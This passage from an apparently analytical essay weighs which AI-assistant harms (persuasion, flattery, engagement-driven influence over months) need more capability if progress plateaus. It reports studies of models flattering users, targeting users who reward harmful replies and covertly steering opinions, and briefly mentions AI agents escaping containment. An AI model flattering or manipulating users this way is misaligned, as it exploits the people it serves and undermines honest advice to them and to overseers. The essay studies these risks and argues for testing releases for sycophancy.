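Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten expert humans in text conversations, but people lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. So the prediction remains untested in the cases that matter most. But an assistant does not have to outperform humans to do harm, since even a mediocre persuader could be enough if someone consults it ten times a day.

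### Which mechanisms need more ability?

The experiments so far give a rough idea of how capable a system has to be to cause each effect.

| Mechanism | Least capable system shown to produce it |
|---|---|
| Delaying a goodbye | A fixed sentence |
| Shifting opinions through suggested wording | GPT-3 |
| Flattering users | Small open models |
| Singling out users who reward harmful replies | Llama-3-8B, with simulated users |
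| Matching an older GPT-4o at political persuasion | Llama-3.1-8B, with a large model choosing its replies |
| Covertly guiding one person over many months | None so far |
| Reliably judging a user's lasting interests | None so far |

Covertly guiding someone over months may require planning. The assistant would have to choose what to say today for its effect months later, then adjust when the person did something unexpected. Williams and colleagues tried to train models over longer conversations, but the training was too unstable to produce more manipulation.

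A lack of data may limit long-range influence as much as a lack of ability does. Suppose a company rewards a model's replies to people who are still subscribers six months later. Someone who received 1,000 replies in that time provides only one result, so the company learns little about which replies mattered. With tens of millions of subscribers, it could still learn that a certain tone keeps people subscribed. It could then use this cruder form of long-range influence during a plateau, even if no model could plan a campaign to influence one person.

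Some remedies need more ability too. An assistant needs good judgement about people to tell whether the novelist wants comfort because he has had a bad day or because he has thought about it and prefers comfort. If models do not have that judgement yet, a plateau would keep them from gaining it, just as it would keep the dangers from growing. Asking him which it is would take much less ability.

Better judgement would not automatically help him either. A model that could identify what he needed could also identify what kept him coming back, and the developer would choose which to reward.

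A plateau would probably make these harms worse at first. Companies would turn to memory, personality and advertising without anyone having to plan it, while the benefits depend on someone paying for long trials, acting on the results and enforcing data exports. Institutions might catch up over ten or twenty years, as they did with car safety, but the delay would harm people who became dependent in the meantime.

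### Is the supposition a distraction?

Some people think imagining a plateau is a dangerous habit. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that computer scientists once named the signs that would make them worry, such as AI agents escaping containment and solving famous mathematical problems. He says those signs have appeared, and he is tired of sceptics who respond by choosing new ones. AI Futures Project likewise objects to setting risks aside as speculative or not immediate enough. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens.

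A researcher who spends a year studying flattery has less time to work on preventing an AI from escaping human control. If the faster forecasts are right, a five-year trial of today's assistants may finish too late to be useful. The assumption of a plateau would do real damage if it led governments to plan for one.

But several of these failures would matter at least as much if progress continued. A more capable model trained on user approval could be better at manipulating users than the small models tested so far, and harder to catch. Officials and engineers deciding whether a powerful system is safe will also use assistants for advice, and they need assistants that will tell them when they are wrong.

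The objection is therefore a better guide to priorities than a reason to ignore the subject. Whether or not AI progress plateaus, it is worthwhile to test each release for sycophancy and delay the launch when testers sense a problem, because a company that overrules its testers about an assistant's tone may also overrule them about something more dangerous.
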